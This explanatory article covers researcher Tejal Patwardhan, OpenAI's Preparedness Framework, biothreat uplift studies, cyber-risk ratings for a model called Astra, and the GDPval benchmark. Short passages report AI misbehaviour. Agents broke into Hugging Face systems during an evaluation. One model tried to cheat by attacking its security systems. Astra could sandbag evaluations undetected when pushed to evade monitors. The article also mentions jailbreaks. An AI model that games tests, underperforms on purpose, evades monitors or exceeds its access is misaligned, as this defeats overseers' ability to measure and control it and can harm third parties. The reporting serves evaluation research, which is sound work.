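# Tejal Patwardhan and frontier-risk assessment in OpenAI's Preparedness team

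## Who is Tejal Patwardhan, and what does OpenAI's Preparedness team do?

Tejal Patwardhan is a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She designs evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. She was first author of OpenAI's January 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helps people find out how to make a biological threat, and first-listed author of GDPval (2025), which compares models' work with that of professionals. Evaluations matter outside research because OpenAI uses some of their results to make decisions. If a model does well enough at certain dangerous tasks, company policy forbids releasing it until protections are in place. In the summer of 2026, evidence from such tests helped slow development of OpenAI's flagship model.

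The January 2024 study appeared about three months after OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which fits with Patwardhan joining the company in autumn 2023. TechCrunch called her OpenAI's evaluations lead in September 2025, and OpenAI described her in June 2026 as leading its frontier evals team ("frontier" means the most capable current models). OpenAI reorganised its safety work in the following weeks, so that description may be out of date as of December 2026. Patwardhan did not head Preparedness; OpenAI named Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist from MIT, as its leader when it announced the team in October 2023.

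Her group began close to Preparedness and seems to have drifted from it. OpenAI's May 2025 job advertisement *Technical Program Manager, Frontier Evals* introduced the post with the Preparedness team's mission of monitoring and predicting what frontier systems can do, with attention to catastrophic misuse. By March 2026, *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* described a team that builds environments "to measure and steer our models". An environment is a simulated setting in which a model works on a task and receives a score, and it can be used for training as well as testing. A later version of that advertisement on OpenAI's own site opened with the Agent Post-Training team, which trains the models behind the company's products. Job advertisements are weak evidence about who reports to whom, but the change of purpose matters because training a model towards a test raises its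 score whether or not its wider ability improves.

### The Preparedness team

OpenAI set up Preparedness to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks". It started with four areas: persuasion tailored to individuals; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. The team's job also included writing a policy for developing models in light of their risks. OpenAI published this policy in December 2023 as the Preparedness Framework.

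OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists, though neither disputes that senior staff now divide the work by subject. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that in July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety with research. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated that report, then added the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A company spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety.

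OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in November, still follows the framework's categories and thresholds.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The process starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use a model to cause such harm, or how the model could cause it on its own. OpenAI uses the threat model to set a threshold, a concrete description of the ability that would make the harm meaningfully more likely. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews and approves the threat models.

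OpenAI then runs a set of automated tests on every model the framework covers before release. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. If the automated tests leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts, a trial in a real laboratory or an assessment by an outside organisation.

A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training or settings testers use to bring out its full ability. OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). It reasons that a determined attacker would find ways round the refusals anyway. If OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that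 make up the trained model, its testers should also try retraining it, since attackers could do the same.

Test results from researchers in Patwardhan's position go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence. It also weighs how sound the tests were, so the decision doesn't follow automatically from a score. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could still happen, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a committee of the board, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice.

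### The 2023 and 2025 versions

The December 2023 framework had four risk categories and four levels: low, medium, high and critical. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower levels, saying they had played no operational part. It also listed five conditions a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then sorted the old categories by those conditions.

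| Category in December 2023 | Treatment from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to research |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to research |
| Persuasion | Removed from the framework |

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the two remaining levels, High and Critical. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, but one at Critical needs them during development because it could do damage even if unreleased.

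For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the person could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the baseline OpenAI chose. A fixed year matters because, if each model were compared with the previous year's, each might add only a little, and the small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model reaching the threshold. A model reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

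The removal of persuasion drew the most press attention, and *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) led with it. OpenAI said that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and mostly needs society-wide remedies, and that it would keep handling persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He pointed to the 2023 definition of Critical persuasion, which described content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. It is hard to see why such an ability could not cause severe harm. The public had also worried about persuasion. About 70% of entrants stressed it in a competition the new team ran in 2023 to find overlooked ways to misuse AI.

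A further change lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### GPT-6 Astra

No OpenAI model reached Critical in any category until 2026. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

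On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level of ability in its upcoming model Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The company was already worried after an incident in July, when some of its agents (models that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

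The formal rating followed on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took control of the host computer once someone opened a web file, and in the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. These expert trials bear most directly on the threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems, because ExploitBench tests only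 known flaws.

OpenAI released the model two days later. It reported that by then Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and planted a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. At first, the company limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task.

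OpenAI broadly followed its own rules, though it interpreted them loosely in places. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating. The company could argue that the new requirements were in place by then. It had also expected to revise the framework before any model got this far, but the revision was still only planned on 18 August, and the September rating used the 2025 wording.

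### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A deeper objection to the 2025 framework, and to nearly all testing of this sort, is that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. When a model succeeds at a task, the testers learn that it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they learn only that it failed with those prompts, tools and amount of effort. To release a model without safeguards, a company needs an upper bound, some assurance that nobody will get dangerous help from it.

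OpenAI accepts the premise, writing in the framework that it treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", takes this uncertainty into account, and will reassess as techniques improve. Testing a model that does not refuse, with the best available tools, narrows the gap between measured and actual capability. But the framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to conclude from low automated scores that a model is below the threshold and to recommend no further action. OpenAI does not specify how much margin for error that conclusion needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from outside the company, makes a similar complaint about the safeguards, calling the High standard "super vague" about how much assurance would be enough.

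In August OpenAI acted on Astra because it could not rule out the ability, which is the right basis for a safety decision. But in its *Safety overview* (2026) for the release, OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. Even so, a low score from such a model is weaker evidence of inability than a low score from GPT-4 was.

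### Main publications

Most of Patwardhan's published work measures capability, but she also co-wrote a 2025 paper on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, misbehaves across unrelated subjects. She and her co-authors traced much of the effect to internal features resembling a "toxic persona" and found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it.

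All of the following are team efforts.

- January 2024: *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (first author).
- August 2024: *SWE-bench Verified*, a human-checked set of 500 software repair problems (co-author).
- October 2024: *MLE-bench*, built from 75 machine-learning competitions (co-author).
- February 2025: *SWE-Lancer*, on paid freelance software jobs (co-author).
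- April 2025: *PaperBench*, on reproducing 20 AI research papers (co-author).
- June 2025: *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (co-author).
- September 2025: *GDPval* (first-listed author).

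## Did GPT-4 help people find out how to make a biological threat?

GPT-4 probably helped a little, but the experiment was too small to show how much. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), by Patwardhan and 12 co-authors, compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had.

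Testers had already got GPT-4 to give out dangerous biological information. But if people can find the same information just as easily with a search engine, the model adds nothing to the risk, so the study needed a comparison group that used only the internet. The researchers hoped their test could serve as a tripwire, meaning a result chosen in advance as a signal that caution and further testing are needed.

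### The experiment

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, from the first idea to release. Everyone did all five tasks in random order. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan.

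OpenAI measured five outcomes. Accuracy meant including the key steps, completeness meant including the details needed to carry them out, and innovation meant finding new approaches. An expert from Gryphon graded these three on 10-point scales without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they found it.

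| Measure | Average change with GPT-4, experts | Average change with GPT-4, students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (10-point scale) | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness (10-point scale) | +0.82 | +0.41 |
| Innovation, time taken, perceived difficulty | No clear change | No clear change |

The gain in completeness may be partly because language models write long, detailed answers, while a person searching the web may find a detail and not write it down. Longer answers could also have helped graders guess who had used the model.

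The table shows a larger gain for experts than for students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get round its refusals. By one count, about 10% of student conversations included a refusal, against 1% for experts. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their knowledge, from the version that refused less, or from both. The students, whose median age was 25, were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

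Other features of the design probably made GPT-4 look less useful than it could have been. The model had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and some participants with access never used it. The five-hour limit on each session seems to have mattered less, since only two of the 100 people didn't finish.

### The statistics

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, so a researcher who runs many tests can expect some false alarms. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people make 50 possible tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

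The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold for each is 0.1%. OpenAI does not state how many tests it corrected for, so 50 is only the most likely figure. It says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, which would have required no correction. It does not specify whether that means the experts, the students or everyone together.

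A small study can easily miss a real effect, and a correction makes this worse. The usual yardstick is the smallest effect that a study would detect 80% of the time. For two groups of 25 and a one-sided test (one that looks only for improvement) at the 5% level, a standard approximation gives:

d ≈ (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25) ≈ 0.70

Here d is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. The 1.645 is the cut-off for a 5% test, and the 0.842 is the extra margin that gives a real effect of size d an 80% chance of passing it. An effect of 0.7 standard deviations is large. It would lift an average participant above about three-quarters of the comparison group. Correcting for 50 tests raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 3.09 and the detectable effect to about 1.1 standard deviations.

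If GPT-4 really improved scores by half a standard deviation, the study would have detected this a little over half the time without the correction and less than one time in ten with it.

OpenAI pointed out that scientists designed most of these methods to avoid false positives, whereas in testing for danger, false negatives are "potentially much more costly". A false alarm leads to more testing and perhaps a delayed release, but a missed danger could mean releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Given that view, it is odd that the researchers put the corrected result in the main text and the uncorrected one in a footnote.

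OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" is also hard to defend, because the data do not set a low upper limit on the gain. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a measured gain of 0.88 points fits a true gain of 1.76 points as well as it fits no gain.

A better method for a tripwire would be to decide beforehand how much uplift would be worrying and then check whether the data rule it out, but nobody had agreed on a figure. OpenAI tried treating an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as the point of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not significant. The researchers said they did not know how large an increase would be dangerous and called for research on the question.

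### The critics

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, argued in February 2024 that the results should worry readers more than comfort them. He mainly objected to the Bonferroni correction, which suits a "fishing expedition" in which a researcher tries many comparisons hoping one will work. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, and he thought one test would have answered it.

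Marcus is largely right, and OpenAI's footnote supports him. But an uncorrected test is fair only if the researchers chose accuracy as their main measure before seeing the results, and OpenAI does not report that they did. Choosing it afterwards because it had risen would also be cherry-picking, though on a small scale. Marcus proposes a larger group of experts and a single test registered in advance, which would settle the question.

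Two of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on all five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point mark with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the five results are not independent. If the random draw happened to put a few especially able biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would tend to raise its results on every task. He also observed that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the mark, against one of the 25 without it, and said this made success four times as likely. That ratio depends on a difference of three people. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 17% of the time, by a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts.

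Marcus was on firmer ground in arguing that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would tell people little about its successors.

An experiment at RAND, an American research institute, seemed to point the other way. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) published the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* in the same month as OpenAI's study. Teams played attackers for up to seven weeks, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and judges scored how workable their plans were. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk".

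According to a summary by the certification company AI CERTs, plans made with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale than plans made without one. If the models had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise about 64% of the time. Plans made with one of the two models scored slightly higher, and plans made with the other scored lower. The team with the highest score concentrated on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals. One team's result is weak evidence, but in OpenAI's study the experts, who had no refusals to get round, also showed the larger gain.

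The two results are compatible. Neither study had enough participants to rule out a moderate effect, and they measured different things. RAND's judges assessed whole plans, in which a good answer at one stage might not make up for a bad one at another, while OpenAI's graders assessed answers to separate questions. OpenAI suggested that its larger sample, different scoring and research version of GPT-4 might explain why the results differed.

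### The tests for o1-preview

Within months, OpenAI was reporting larger gains. On a test that asked for long written answers about biological threats, novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024. Experts with the internet scored 30–50%. These figures were compiled from several OpenAI documents in an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o working alone scored about 0% on what seems to be the same test. The company may have changed the questions or the grading. If it didn't, the results show that a model can help people a great deal on a test it fails by itself.

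The essay was mainly about o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI rated it "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk under the 2023 framework, meaning it could help experts but not novices. The company reasoned that making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. It was preparing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before the test was finished. OpenAI cited three multiple-choice tests instead.

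A multiple-choice test can be evidence that a model is safe only if the test is clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails it. Planned Obsolescence checked each test against that standard.

| Test | o1-preview's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | 81% | About 79%, with Google |
| Gryphon's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% | Not published |
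| Cloning Scenarios (working out the results of DNA experiments) | 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

The model matched the experts on the first test, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether it did on the second, because the company published no human score. (Both the 69% and the 39% come from a nearly finished version of o1-preview.) The experts clearly outscored the model only on Cloning Scenarios, where they had software that it lacked. The critic conceded that the US AI Safety Institute had since given o1-preview such software and seen no clear improvement. But Cloning Scenarios is meant for professional research, and some of its questions may be harder than anything an attacker would need to solve, so a poor score on it is weak evidence of safety.

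The essay shows that OpenAI's published evidence was not enough to determine whether o1-preview could help a novice make a weapon. The critic could make this case only because OpenAI had published more detail than its competitors.

### The first High rating

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold in biology. It said that o3, its most capable reasoning model at the time, was still below that level. It also admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

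The first High rating came a month later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. The model could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as High as a precaution and apply the matching safeguards. The safeguards OpenAI had described in June included training models to withhold step-by-step instructions, automatic monitors that block suspicious answers, and human review of some accounts.

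This is close to what Patwardhan and her co-authors had argued for in 2024. They wrote that missing a danger could be far worse than raising a false alarm, but still reported their results by the ordinary standard, under which an effect doesn't count until the evidence for it is strong. In July 2025 OpenAI put safeguards in place without waiting for strong evidence, but outsiders learn less about what the model can do from a High rating made on this basis. The rating could mean that a novice would get substantial help, or only that OpenAI could no longer rule that out.

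### From written answers to the laboratory

OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that someone with a correct written answer would still have much to do to make a working weapon. Its researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Because biological attacks have still been rare, they suspected that the real obstacles were access to a laboratory and the skill to work in one. If so, even a large gain in information might add little to the danger.

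Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks. The tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

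Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant.

The models do seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without, a difference that narrowly missed significance. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 times, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

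Like OpenAI's trial, this one had low statistical power. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models don't help beginners dramatically, but poor evidence against a modest effect.

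The participants' experience helps explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination more easily by watching than by reading. The models also often made mistakes on tasks that involved analysing DNA sequences, and a novice may not know enough to catch them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. As the trial went on, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

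The trial cannot show whether OpenAI was right about ChatGPT agent, which was not among the models the researchers listed. The laboratory was already equipped, which removed one obstacle an attacker would face. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

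### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that both meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. Neither is rated Critical in that category. Mowshowitz doubts that they deserve a Critical rating but is "not so confident that they don't", partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

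Models now far outscore experts on written questions. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the independent biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that Astra scored about 61% on a difficult test of practical virology, for which the expert baseline is 21.6%. SecureBio saw no sudden jump over earlier models, but it did find a fault in the safeguards. With OpenAI's separate filters turned off, an early version of Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them.

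OpenAI has also begun to test more of the work that follows the written answer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation in which Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, operating the instruments and recovering from mistakes. An attacker with an automated laboratory might not be held back by a lack of manual skills, as the novices in the 2025 trial were. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science used a version of Astra without safeguards to look for new threats, and judged it weak at producing ideas for them.

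These tests measure what Astra can do by itself or with experts, but they do not compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. For the laboratory simulation, OpenAI says it does not yet have "an indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift", the same gap that Patwardhan and her co-authors identified in January 2024.

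## How does GDPval compare AI models with professionals?

In GDPval, a model and a professional complete the same assignment, and other members of that profession judge whose work is better without being told which is which. The model works alone, whereas people in the 2024 biology study worked with GPT-4. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) offered the benchmark as an early measure of how AI could affect the economy, since a new technology can take years to show up in figures on adoption or growth. Nine of the paper's 19 authors, including Patwardhan, contributed equally.

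GDPval, which is not a Preparedness test, takes its tasks from ordinary jobs rather than threat models. A high score is therefore evidence that a model is economically useful, but weak evidence about whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### The tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%). Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. To identify these, they had GPT-4o label each task in the US Department of Labor's job descriptions as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations, which include lawyers,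 software developers, registered nurses and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years' experience in these jobs, and an average of 14. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work that a professional produced in response. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and at least three people reviewed each task. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average task takes about seven hours, though half of the full set takes four hours or less.

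OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, as the gold subset, and bases its headline results on them. One public task for accountants and auditors includes a spreadsheet of financial-crime risk measures for two successive quarters. The auditor has to work out how many entries to check for 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable error rate, calculate how each measure changed between the quarters, and select a sample that meets a list of criteria. The answer is a spreadsheet that shows the workings.

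GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so concierges count as much as nurses in the overall score, although American nurses earn $323 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that AI can do half the work in these 44 occupations, or half the work in the economy.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to base a general benchmark on shares of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where very capable models pay off most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and their own benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That approach makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but less so for OpenAI's purpose, which was to find out which ordinary jobs AI might change. However, GDPval has only five public tasks per job, too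 few to reveal much about any one job.

### The grading

Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt against the professional's version. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which took more than an hour each on average. Graders could prefer the model's work, prefer the professional's, or call a tie. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work, but OpenAI usually publishes a combined figure for wins and ties.

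The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the content unchanged, and some models have recognisable habits. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who spotted the AI's work might have favoured it or marked it down, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

Experts also often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. On this measure, agreement between experts averaged 71%. Coin tosses would give 50%, so a single expert's verdict on any one task is unreliable. Averaging over many graders removes much of this noise.

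OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which experts agreed with each other. The grader did worse when judging capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own answers, and it could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts for grading.

### The 2025 results

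Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored highest of the seven models in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. GPT-5 scored 39.0%, and GPT-4o, released a little over a year earlier, scored 12.5%.

It is hard to tell which of these figures count ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as wins alone where they give 39.0% for GPT-5. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave GPT-5 38% with ties included, according to Blockchain News' *GPT-5.2 Achieves 70% Expert Preference in GDPval Benchmark*, so the 39.0% probably includes them too. The 70% in that headline adds to the confusion because it also counts ties. The paper also reports that models match or beat experts in "just over half the tasks", but the 47.6% figure fits the "just under half" given in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025),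 the web page published with the paper.

Counting ties also makes a score near 50% look closer to equality than it is. If two equally good workers tied in 10% of comparisons, each would win 45% and therefore win or tie 55%.

Claude did best on appearance, such as the layout of slides, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. Some of GPT-5's losses had little to do with how well it understood the work, since more than half of the PDFs it produced contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a page of general instructions telling it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. This is another example of the elicitation problem, because the first score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

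To find out how bad the failures were, OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and about 26% were "bad", or unfit for use. About 3% were "catastrophic", meaning that using the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In about 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the human's.

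If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, then about 1.8% of its work was catastrophic, or roughly one piece in 55. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI did not check for catastrophic failures in the comparisons that GPT-5 won.

### How much time would a model save?

OpenAI says on its web page that models complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, but acknowledges that this leaves out the time people spend checking and fixing the work. The paper includes a more useful calculation.

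Suppose a professional gives a task to the model, reviews the result, and does the whole task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. Let H be the time the professional needs to do the task alone, M the time the model takes, R the time needed to review its work, and w the chance that the work is good enough, for which the researchers use the win rate. The professional always spends M + R, and with probability 1 − w spends H as well:

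expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

For the gold subset, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 0.39, which gives:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

Using the model is therefore only 1.12 times as fast as working without it. If one ignores the review and the failures, it is about 90 times as fast (404 ÷ 4.5).

The model saves time only if M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which simplifies to:

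w > (M + R) / H = 113.5 / 404 ≈ 0.28

If a model's win rate is below about 28%, reviewing its work takes more time than its successes save. GPT-4o's win rate was well below this, so using it would have slowed professionals down.

| Model | Win rate (probably counting ties) | Speed-up ignoring review | Speed-up if tried once | Speed-up if retried until it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
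| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The last column is probably too optimistic because it uses the average win rate, which assumes that a model that has just failed a task is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on any other task. Some tasks are beyond the model, and on those a professional would keep reviewing bad work. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a person would improve the prompt after each failure and review faster with practice.

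The review time is uncertain too. OpenAI timed graders who were new to the task and had the human version for comparison. A professional checking a model's work on their own project would already know the background, which should save time, but would have no finished version to compare it with and might miss errors.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of those missed errors. By the same method, trying GPT-5 once saved about $54 on a task that cost $361. Suppose that 1.8% of its work was catastrophic and reviewers missed one such failure in ten. If each missed failure cost $30,000 on average, the saving would disappear. A wrong diagnosis or a botched contract could plausibly cost that much, but a badly written sales email plausibly would not. The same win rate could therefore justify using a model in one job but not in another.

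### What the tasks leave out

GDPval tasks are one-shot, meaning the model receives a full description of what to do, submits its work and gets no feedback. At work, though, people often have to find out what the task is first. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. The benchmark also leaves out manual work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, specialised company software, personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

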